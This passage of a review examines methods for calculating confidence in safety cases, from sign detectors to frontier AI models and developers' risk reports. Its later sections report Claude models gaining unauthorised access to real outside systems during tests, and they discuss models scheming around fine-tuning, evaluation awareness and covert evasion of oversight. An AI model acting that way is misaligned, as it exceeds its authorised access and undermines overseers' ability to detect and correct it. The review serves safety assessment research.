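Nobody disagreed, but the survey only measures whether the method looks promising. Graydon and Holloway note that survey participants sometimes feel they should give answers that support the researchers' hypothesis. More basically, the experts had no data on the method's accuracy, so they could only guess. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments*, from the Toulouse group, also uses a survey of safety experts as a preliminary validation.

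### A method designed to pass the counterexamples

In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) tested a new method against the NASA counterexamples. Their Bayesian network calculates a lower limit on belief in the top claim by counting only the cases where all the premises hold. They built a safety case with two hazards, extended it to 20, and then made four of the changes on which earlier methods had failed.

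| Situation | Belief in the top claim |
|---|---|
| 2 hazards, good evidence | 0.81 |
| 20 hazards, good evidence | 0.56 |
| 20 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |
| 20 hazards, evidence against one | 0.057 |
| 2 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.08 |
| 20 hazards, distrusted hazard list | 0.063 |
| 20 hazards, mostly very high confidence | 0.60 |
| 20 hazards, mostly high confidence | 0.19 |

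Belief falls sharply when it should, and the calculation now distinguishes ordinary imperfections from a known problem. Nešić and colleagues conclude that the calculation is sound and that its results can be trusted if the inputs are reliable.

The test is weaker than this suggests, because it only checks whether belief moves in the expected direction. When evidence is missing, they set the probability of the affected claim to 0.1. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.1 gives nearly the published 0.057, so the result mostly confirms that the method multiplies the two numbers. They also chose the main inputs to make the first figure similar to the one in the NASA study.

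The difference between "mostly very high" and "mostly high" confidence depends on the numbers assigned to those words. Nešić and colleagues set "very high" to 0.99 and "high" to 0.9, but on Cyra and Górski's scale the same words stand for 0.8 and 0.6. With those lower values, the 13 hazards rated "very high" and the one rated "high" would limit belief in the top claim to at most 0.8¹³ × 0.6 ≈ 0.03, so the new method would have the same problem as the old one.

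The scope of the hazards also matters. Nešić and colleagues argue that a system with 20 imperfectly controlled hazards should inspire less belief than a system with two. This is true if the system has more ways to cause harm. But if an analyst has only divided two broad hazards into 20 narrow ones, the fall from 0.81 to 0.56 results from how the hazards were described. Their direct test of scope compares 0.057 with 0.08, but one missing item has already pushed both figures close to zero, leaving little room for a difference.

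They don't say how much belief is enough to approve a system, and they expect the threshold to differ between companies, systems and stages of development. Graydon and Holloway found the same gap in the earlier methods. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell whether 0.56 is a warning or a good result for a system of that size, and nobody can check whether decisions based on the figure would have been right.

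### Three tests for a confidence method

Graydon and Holloway propose three kinds of study that would provide better evidence.

To test repeatability, several assessors apply the same method to the same argument. If their results differ widely, the results depend on the assessor as well as the argument. The students' repeated ratings are a partial test because they show how much one person's judgment varies. A full test would also compare different people. A method that always reported "medium" confidence would be perfectly repeatable, so agreement alone does not show that the results deserve trust.

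If several engineers each write an acceptable safety argument from the same facts about a system, the method should give all of the arguments similar results. Testing this would be a stricter version of the merged-hazards example, and would also reveal methods that give a worse result when an author adds an intermediate claim. The test needs no accident data, so researchers could run it now with invented systems.

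If the calculated numbers deserve trust, systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents. This is the most important test and by far the hardest, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. Systems with low confidence may also never enter service, or may enter it only with extra precautions that make their accident records better than the original evidence justified. Researchers could start with smaller claims that later prove true or false, such as "this software meets its timing requirements". If about one in ten of the claims rated at 0.9 turns out to be false, the ratings are accurate at that level, at least for claims of that kind.

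## Where are the methods used for engineered systems and machine-learning components?

Few people calculate confidence for real systems, so records that link calculated confidence to later safety will build up slowly. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on assurance cases in fields including cars, aircraft, railways and nuclear power. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Published examples, from offshore cranes to traffic-sign cameras, mostly show how a calculation works, not that a regulator relied on the result.

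### What practitioners use

All 19 participants relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had searched for defeaters, nine had used checklists, and five described a stricter review that examines every step of the argument. One participant's organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it first looked for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix.

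Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods. Eleven knew about the methods but had never used them on a real system, so most of the distrust doesn't come from bad results. Some said nobody knows whether the methods work, and that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". One expected a regulator to ask where a confidence of 86% came from and thought the mathematics would be hard to defend. Another doubted that experts could reliably turn what they know into numbers.

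The methods also need a lot of numbers. Diemert, Shortt and Weber mention an industrial case with about 500 elements. The Toulouse group's belief-function method needs at least three numbers for each element, so for a case that size someone would have to choose at least 1,500 numbers and someone else would have to review them.

One of the two participants who had used a quantitative method liked it, and the other's opinion was unclear. The one who liked it found that experts gave more useful answers when reacting to a starting estimate, even an arbitrary one, though such an estimate could also pull their answers towards it.

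Despite the distrust, 16 participants thought confidence assessment in general should be mandatory or at least recommended. But only six had used the results of any method to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers and others. The participants' complaints influenced Certus, the language of verbal ratings that Diemert later developed.

The interviewers spoke to only 19 people, whom they recruited through their own professional networks, so the results cannot show how common each method is across industry. Still, the participants had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance, and few had calculated confidence for a real system, which suggests that the practice is uncommon.

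### What safety standards ask for

Standards for cars, railway signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas require assurance cases, but one participant complained that the standards don't explain how to assess confidence in those cases. For example, Idmessaoud and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic systems, proposes argument structures, and that drawing these in GSN does not address uncertainty about whether the argument is valid.

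ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI in the safety-related functions of road vehicles. ISO explains in the introduction that the applications are too varied, and the technology is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. Developers instead have to write an assurance argument for each project. The document has sections on quantitative targets, qualitative arguments, evaluating the argument, collecting data from vehicles in use, and re-evaluating the argument periodically.

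Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies this framework to a camera system that detects stop signs. The safety analysis starts from the acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins uses the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to turn this into a requirement that the detector correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. The detector must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

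The 95% is part of the claim, and a separate argument has to justify confidence in that claim. The wording leaves open whether misses in different frames are independent. If they were, the detector would miss the same sign in ten frames in a row only about once in 10 trillion times. But a branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. A detector that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the other one also meets the 95% requirement, but is far more dangerous than one whose misses are independent.

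### Nuclear and railway applications

Regulators accepted such a claim, a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, when they approved the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Engineers needed a number because the safety case for the whole plant combines the failure probabilities of its parts. Hafver and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting probabilities inside claims in this way. Experts then still have to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves, but nobody has to calculate it.

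*Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (Wang, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) uses belief functions more ambitiously. The European standard EN 50129, which requires a safety case for electronic signalling systems, sets high-level safety objectives and recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level. It doesn't explain how the techniques achieve the objectives, and its recommendations rest on experts' belief that the techniques work.

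The researchers drew this missing argument in GSN, using EN 50129 and its related standards. They then surveyed safety experts to estimate the parameters of a belief-function model, and demonstrated the model on a wheel slide protection system, which stops a train's wheels from sliding during braking. The model reveals an assumption that the standard usually leaves hidden, and engineers could use it to find recommendations with weak support. However, a survey about a technique measures confidence in the technique in general, so the assessor of a particular train still has to find out how well its developers applied the technique.

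### How much does a recall of 98% prove?

Machine-learning components suit calculation better, because engineers can run them on thousands of labelled images and count the errors. Subjective logic turns such counts directly into opinions, and researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems have used it in several studies.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, trained a neural network to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. They focused on construction signs, because a car that drives itself on a motorway should return control to the driver before it reaches roadworks. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test images. This is a recall of 98%, where recall means the share of real signs that the network finds. They then adjusted the figure in three steps:

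1. **Sample size.** The 470 successes and 10 failures give an opinion of (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). The corresponding Beta distribution puts the true recall between 95.6% and 99.1%, so they suggest 95.6% as a cautious value.
2. **Calibration.** A well-calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Herd and Burton give a belief of 0.995 to good calibration and use it to discount the opinion about recall, which lowers the cautious value to 94%.
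3. **Data coverage.** They discount again by the share of relevant driving conditions that the data include. With 99% coverage the cautious value is 91%, and with 90% coverage it is 70%.

The first step uses ordinary statistics and is hard to dispute, although the published ranges match 99% intervals instead of the stated 95% ones. With 95% intervals, the cautious values in the first two steps would be about 96.2% and 95.2%.

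The second step is more questionable. Recall counts a correct answer the same whether the network's confidence was 60% or 99%. Calibration matters most when another part of the car uses that confidence to make a decision.

Coverage matters for recall, but the third step seems too severe. With the usual prior weight of 2, 90% coverage leaves an opinion equivalent to only about 17 observations, so the other 463 images hardly count. Even if the missing conditions made up a tenth of all driving and the network missed every sign in them, its overall recall would still be about 88%, before allowing for sample size.

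Full coverage is also difficult. Herd and Burton list example driving conditions in seven dimensions, including time of day, rain and the state of the road. These produce 167 possible pairs of conditions and 960 full combinations, so 480 images could cover at most half of the full combinations. They acknowledge that further empirical work is needed to show how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

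### When the test conditions do not hold

The network's recall is weak evidence of how it will perform when the camera is dirty or the weather is worse than anything in the tests. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, address this with a safety contract, which states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. Their example contract guarantees that, if the camera works properly and the weather is within specified limits, the function does not miss construction signs.

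Their argument has one claim about performance when the assumptions hold and another about resilience when they don't. Resilience requires the car to detect the problem and switch the function off. They assume that nothing is yet known about any such safeguard.

| Claim | Basis | For | Against | Uncertain | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | "Very likely true with high confidence" | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 |
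| The function works if they hold | 500 of 510 signs recognised | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.979 |
| The system is safe if they do not | No information | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The function meets its requirements | Deduced from the other three | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 |

The top claim has an expected probability of 0.98, with a lower limit of 0.896. The 0.98 is surprisingly high, because it is the same as the recall under good conditions, even though there is a 9% chance that the conditions are not good. An ordinary weighted average gives

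0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936.

The difference comes from the base rate. The published result fits a base rate of about 0.98 for the top claim, which a standard subjective logic formula derives from the only branch with evidence. In effect, the calculation assumes that the function also works 98% of the time with a faulty camera. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower limit would drop to about 0.80. If the car had no safeguard, the expected probability would be 0.892.

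The separate claims are still useful to a developer because they show that more test images would hardly help. Performance under good conditions already has strong evidence, while resilience has none. A safeguard that worked 95% of the time would raise the weighted average from 0.936 to 0.976.

### Estimates for each driving situation

A contract with one set of assumptions still treats all acceptable conditions alike. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides these conditions into situations, such as "rainy and night", and keeps a separate opinion for each. The component can run in "shadow mode", where it processes real camera images without controlling the car, so engineers can safely count its successes and failures.

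The car may be unable to determine exactly which situation it is in, so CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance of rain and the detector misses a pedestrian, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. To get an overall figure, it weights the opinions by how often each situation occurs.

In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 observations, the estimates approached the failure rates that the researchers had set. They then tested an object detector called YOLOv12 on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. These are some of the results for detecting people:

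| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog. With only 22 people, the true recall in fog could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.44, but even 0.44 is well below 0.65. Herd and colleagues suggest restricting use in fog or collecting more data. A restriction seems the better first response, unless the 22 people came from so few images that their results can't count as separate observations.

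The overall estimate from CUBICS is also 0.653. Its uncertainty is 21 times that of the pooled estimate, but this only widens the margin of error from about 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. The separate estimates are more useful in practice because engineers can reweight them for a different place, which they can't do with the pooled count. For example, if a tenth of the people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, recall would fall to about 0.61.

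When data are scarce, prior assumptions influence the estimate. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but barely changes the estimate for clear days. In the most extreme case, the data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, from which an engineer can conclude little except that more tests are needed.

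Labelling errors are a more serious problem. The researchers moved increasing amounts of clear-day data into the records for snow and fog, and concluded that the order of the risks stays the same at realistic error rates. They also say that such errors do not produce falsely precise results. But by their own formulas, if just 1% of the clear-day observations end up in the fog record, the estimated recall for fog rises from 0.25 to 0.51 and the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. The detector would appear both better and more thoroughly tested than it is. Engineers should check the labels by hand before relying on the record for a rare situation.

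### A crack detector without numbers

The three-valued method of Hafver and colleagues avoids estimates like these. To get from their crack detector's good results on test images to the top claim, that it matches an expert's close-up inspection, the argument needs several further claims:

- The test images resemble those from real inspections, which they suppose has strong support.
- The photographs cover at least the areas that an expert would have inspected, which they accept as an assumption because someone can check it.
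- Experts find as many cracks in photographs as on the structure itself, which remains in doubt.

The last doubt leaves the top claim "uncertain". Subjective logic would instead discount the test result and give a somewhat lower figure with more uncertainty. A reader might accept that figure without noticing that nobody has compared photographs with physical inspection. The three-valued result draws attention to the missing comparison, which engineers could make by having experts inspect the same structure both from photographs and in person.

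But a machine-learning component always makes some errors, so a claim about it needs a threshold to be true or false. Suppose the claim is that recall is at least 0.6 in every permitted situation. The YOLOv12 results would make this true for clear days. For fog at dawn or dusk it would probably be "uncertain", because 22 people are too few for strong knowledge, and the top claim would then be uncertain too. The developer could exclude fog from the permitted conditions or collect more data. The developer would still need the counts to choose a label for each situation, so the two approaches work better together than alone.

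### Rare situations and old data

Dividing the evidence by situation greatly increases the amount of testing. Suppose a detector must find 95% of signs in every situation. If every recall is equally credible beforehand, the formula for failure-free tests gives 95% confidence after 58 independent signs without a miss. For the 960 combinations in Herd and Burton's example list, that is 55,680 signs. Ten dimensions with three values each would produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues suggest models that share information between situations, but the developer would then have to justify assuming, for example, that rain has a similar effect by day and by night.

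Even with more data, cases within a situation would still differ in some ways. A miss counts the same for a nearby pedestrian as for a distant one, although the nearby one matters more. The detector may also do worse with people in dark clothing, but the situations aren't defined by clothing. A situation that nobody thought of has no estimate, so the overall figure can't account for it.

Conditions also change after the tests. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimate adjusts slowly. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.65 over 10,000 observations, and then a damaged lens reduces its recall to 0.40 for the next 1,000. The estimate would still be 0.63. The refuting challenger in the traffic-cone example lowers belief immediately, but it could lower it too far after a short run of chance failures.

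Engineers could also discard old observations. This is reasonable after they retrain a network, since the earlier record describes a different network. ISO lists retraining together with renewed validation and approval. But for gradual changes, discarding data weakens the estimates for rare situations. Only 22 of the 24,650 people in the YOLOv12 test appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, so a record of the latest 1,000 observations would contain about one such person.

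## How is confidence assessed in safety cases for frontier AI models?

Engineers can estimate a sign detector's recall by counting the signs it misses. Counting is less useful for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the main concern is serious harm that has not happened yet. Their developers also have no guideline like aviation's DO-178C that specifies how much assurance is enough. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case for such a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has instead published risk reports in which it grades its claims in words.

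### An argument from inability

Barrett and colleagues started from a published template for an inability argument, which claims that a model is not capable of causing the harm. (A control argument, by contrast, accepts that the model could cause harm and relies on safeguards.) The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and it has two subclaims:

- The model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
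- The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

Test scores support the first subclaim. For example, the template includes a claim that the model scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of tasks. Anyone with the records can check the score, so the main doubt is whether a low score means low ability.

The second subclaim is harder to support because nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on monitoring after deployment. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a hypothetical argument, in which they assume that no past novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. The cost of a new kind of attack should then stay below that figure if the developer can detect it and withdraw the model within seven days. They allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety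 case and one for taking the model offline.

The two seven-day periods don't match. The historical losses are counted from detection, so they leave out any that came before it. One defeater Barrett and colleagues list is that some novel attacks have gone undetected for many weeks.

A developer can be slow to detect an incident even when it holds all the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. One happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

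Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 because its published description was recent and detailed enough to follow. Its inventors had also replied to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Barrett and colleagues knew of the doubts about calculated confidence and wanted to find out whether the method would still be useful for a frontier model.

### A panel of language models

Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how experts should arrive at their probabilities. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their estimates. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The procedure stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The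 final figure was an average weighted towards copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

The panel was validated on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the human forecasts were sometimes over six months more up to date.

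This result is encouraging, but calibration is only part of forecasting skill. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The actual panel's answers were less extreme than the human ones. The questions also had definite outcomes, unlike many doubts about a safety case.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the template would hold:

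| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks grow faster than monitoring improves | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
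| The model schemes to get around fine-tuning | 19% |

If the first estimate is right, the probability that none of the eight defeaters holds is at most 27%. If the defeaters are independent, that probability is about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of these defeaters before finishing a real safety case.

Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between 4 and 7 percentage points, so the procedure is fairly repeatable, but this doesn't show that its estimates are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same training data and probably many of the same mistakes, even when they are given different roles, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.

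Developers could use such estimates to decide which defeater to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater holds + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

With equal weights and hypothetical inputs, the defeater about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38, and the defeater that staff might not follow the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85. Most of each score comes from the probability. The first defeater would still score 1.25 even if refuting it did not raise confidence, so the formula is of little use until the weights are adjusted.

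### Why each component needs 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues assumed the inputs to the confidence calculation instead of using the panel. The argument for withdrawing the model has seven components: a confidence and a sideclaim for each of the three steps, and another sideclaim that the steps follow one another without delay.

| Claim | Confidence from evidence | Sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
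| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Staff take the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The steps follow without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the last column gives a confidence of 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives 0.

They then asked how good the components would have to be for an overall confidence of 95%. If all seven have the same confidence *p*, the two rules give nearly the same answer:

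*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* = 0.9927

7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* = 0.9929

Each component therefore needs a confidence of about 99.3%. An argument with 70 components would need 99.93% for each.

A well-calibrated expert who is 99.3% confident will be wrong in about one of every 140 judgments. Experts may be that accurate when judging a test score, but one of these components is a forecast that executives will shut down a profitable product within a day. The panel also probably couldn't distinguish 99.3% from, say, 97%, since its estimates varied by several percentage points between runs.

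### Arguments that need less from each part

Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method hardly helps here because it also multiplies the confidences when steps must succeed in sequence, so the developer would have to change the argument.

One change is to limit the total time instead of the time for each step. If detection takes two days, revision two days and shutdown one day, the total is five days, so the developer meets the seven-day limit even though detection took longer than claimed. Barrett and colleagues mention that time saved in one step can make up for a delay in another, which the product rule ignores. They also suggest that putting a probability inside the claim might make high confidence easier to reach. For instance, the developer could claim that the process takes longer than seven days in at most one case in twenty.

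The developer could also let staff suspend the model before they revise the safety case. This would remove two components, and the remaining five would each need 99.0%.

Separate sources of evidence for the same claim would help more. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could detect attacks both by analysing dark-web chat groups and by using reports shared between companies' security teams. If the two sources are independent, each needs only 91.5% confidence for the pair to reach 99.3%. With three independent sources, each needs 81%. But an attacker who avoids talking online and leaves few traces in company networks could escape both kinds of monitoring.

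### Several evaluations with the same weakness

Independence is also a problem for the test scores behind the first subclaim. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability. An evaluation might miss it for a reason of its own, such as badly chosen tasks, with a probability of 0.1. There is also a 0.05 chance that every evaluation misses it, because the testers don't know how to get the model's best performance. The probability that *n* evaluations all miss the ability is

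0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

Suppose also that a model without the ability always gets a clean result, and that the assessor starts with even odds. Bayes' theorem then gives these confidences that the model lacks the ability:

| Clean evaluations | With the shared weakness | If they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 0.952 | almost 1 |

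The figures are invented, but any weakness the evaluations share limits confidence in this way. The second evaluation is useful because it covers mistakes specific to the first. After the third, more evaluations of the same kind add almost nothing, and confidence never reaches 99.3%.

A different kind of test can raise the limit. Suppose the developer adds a study in which skilled attackers retrain the model and try to use it, and this study would miss the ability one time in five, for reasons unrelated to the weakness the evaluations share. If the study and three evaluations all find no sign of the ability, confidence rises to 0.990. Adding this mediocre test raises confidence more than adding seven further evaluations with the shared weakness would.

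Shared weaknesses do occur. All four incidents that Anthropic investigated happened in evaluations from the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Another possible weakness is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

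### What changed in 2026

An inability argument also needs tasks that the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities from these tests. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

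For cyberattacks, the evidence against inability is more direct. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude models gained access to real systems while running without the cyber safeguards that come with its released models.

The template's first subclaim also concerns a model without safeguards. A model that can get into real systems on its own could probably help an attacker do the same, so for these models the incidents are rebutting defeaters of that subclaim. High confidence in other parts of the argument can't offset them.

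We can't estimate from four incidents how often the models would succeed against a well-defended company. But the incidents involved real systems, so they still bear on the subclaim, which covers every realistic setting.

An inability claim may still hold for much weaker models, but it can go out of date quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, was the first language model that could automatically find many severe software vulnerabilities.

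Barrett and colleagues expected arguments about control and trustworthiness to replace inability arguments as models improved. For the strongest models, a safety case for cyber misuse now has to show that the safeguards work. The method for combining confidences can stay the same, but the evidence has to be about safeguards, monitoring and access instead of tasks the model failed.

### Confidence in developers' risk reports

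Anthropic's reports cover misalignment, where a model acts on aims that its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's rating was still "very low" in February 2026 but rose to "low" in August, though these labels don't specify the size of the increase. According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

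The August report bases its misalignment assessment on eight claims. One is that unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of these particular models produced it.
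- It is "unlikely" given the results of the alignment assessment.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the subclaims, which makes sense only if the subclaims are at least partly independent. Suppose, using invented percentages, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the subclaims are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 0.5%. If the weaker subclaims add nothing to the strongest, the doubt stays at 20%. The doubt left in the conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much the subclaims overlap.

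Another of the eight claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them get around the company's oversight. The good record of earlier models and the good results of the alignment assessment overlap as evidence because both would be much weaker if this claim were false.

Other parts of the report argue that Anthropic would probably stop harm before it became catastrophic. Suppose this requires four steps: a model makes several attempts, some of them reach monitored systems, the monitoring catches at least one, and staff respond in time. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all four happen is only 41%, so a chain of likely steps may not be likely as a whole.

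Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims provide some of this structure, because an outsider can see which claim supports which. But an outsider can't check a word such as "unlikely" against later events without knowing what range of probabilities it covers.

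### Accepting the conclusion but not the reasons

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

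The reviewers based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different section of the February report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations.

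In the equivalent section of the August report, Anthropic set its threshold for concern at AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up. Anthropic said its models had not reached this threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

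In the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's judgment. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers should therefore leave more belief uncommitted than METR does.

### The October judgment as an opinion and as a probability

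Barrett and colleagues mention Dempster-Shafer theory as an alternative to their formulas because it separates uncertainty from disbelief, but did not try it. A small example shows how the theory could record the October review.

Suppose two independent reasons support the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and either is enough: the model's capabilities are too limited, or its alignment and safeguards are good enough. A developer and a reviewer both give the first reason a mass of 0.6. The developer gives the second reason 0.75, but the reviewer gives it only 0.1. Neither has evidence that the claim is false, so the remaining mass is uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.90 for the developer and 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 for the reviewer.

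Now suppose the developer builds a more capable model, and support from limited capabilities falls to 0.1. The probabilities below use a base rate of 0.5.

| Assessor and model | For | Against | Uncommitted | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Reviewer, current model | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Developer, next model | 0.78 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
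| Reviewer, next model | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

For the current model, both assessors could write "the risk is probably low". The single probability of 0.82 makes the reviewer look slightly less optimistic than the developer. The reviewer's opinion shows that more than a third of their belief is uncommitted, which is closer to their complaint that the evidence is inadequate.

For the next model, the reviewer's 0.60 comes mostly from the base rate. It would be 0.27 with a base rate of 0.1 and 0.92 with a base rate of 0.9, while the belief would stay at 0.19.

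However, even the opinion doesn't show why the reviewer's belief would fall so far. To see why, the reader needs the separate figures for capabilities and for alignment and safeguards. A regulator who sees only that the two assessors agree about the current model could easily assume they would also agree about the next one.
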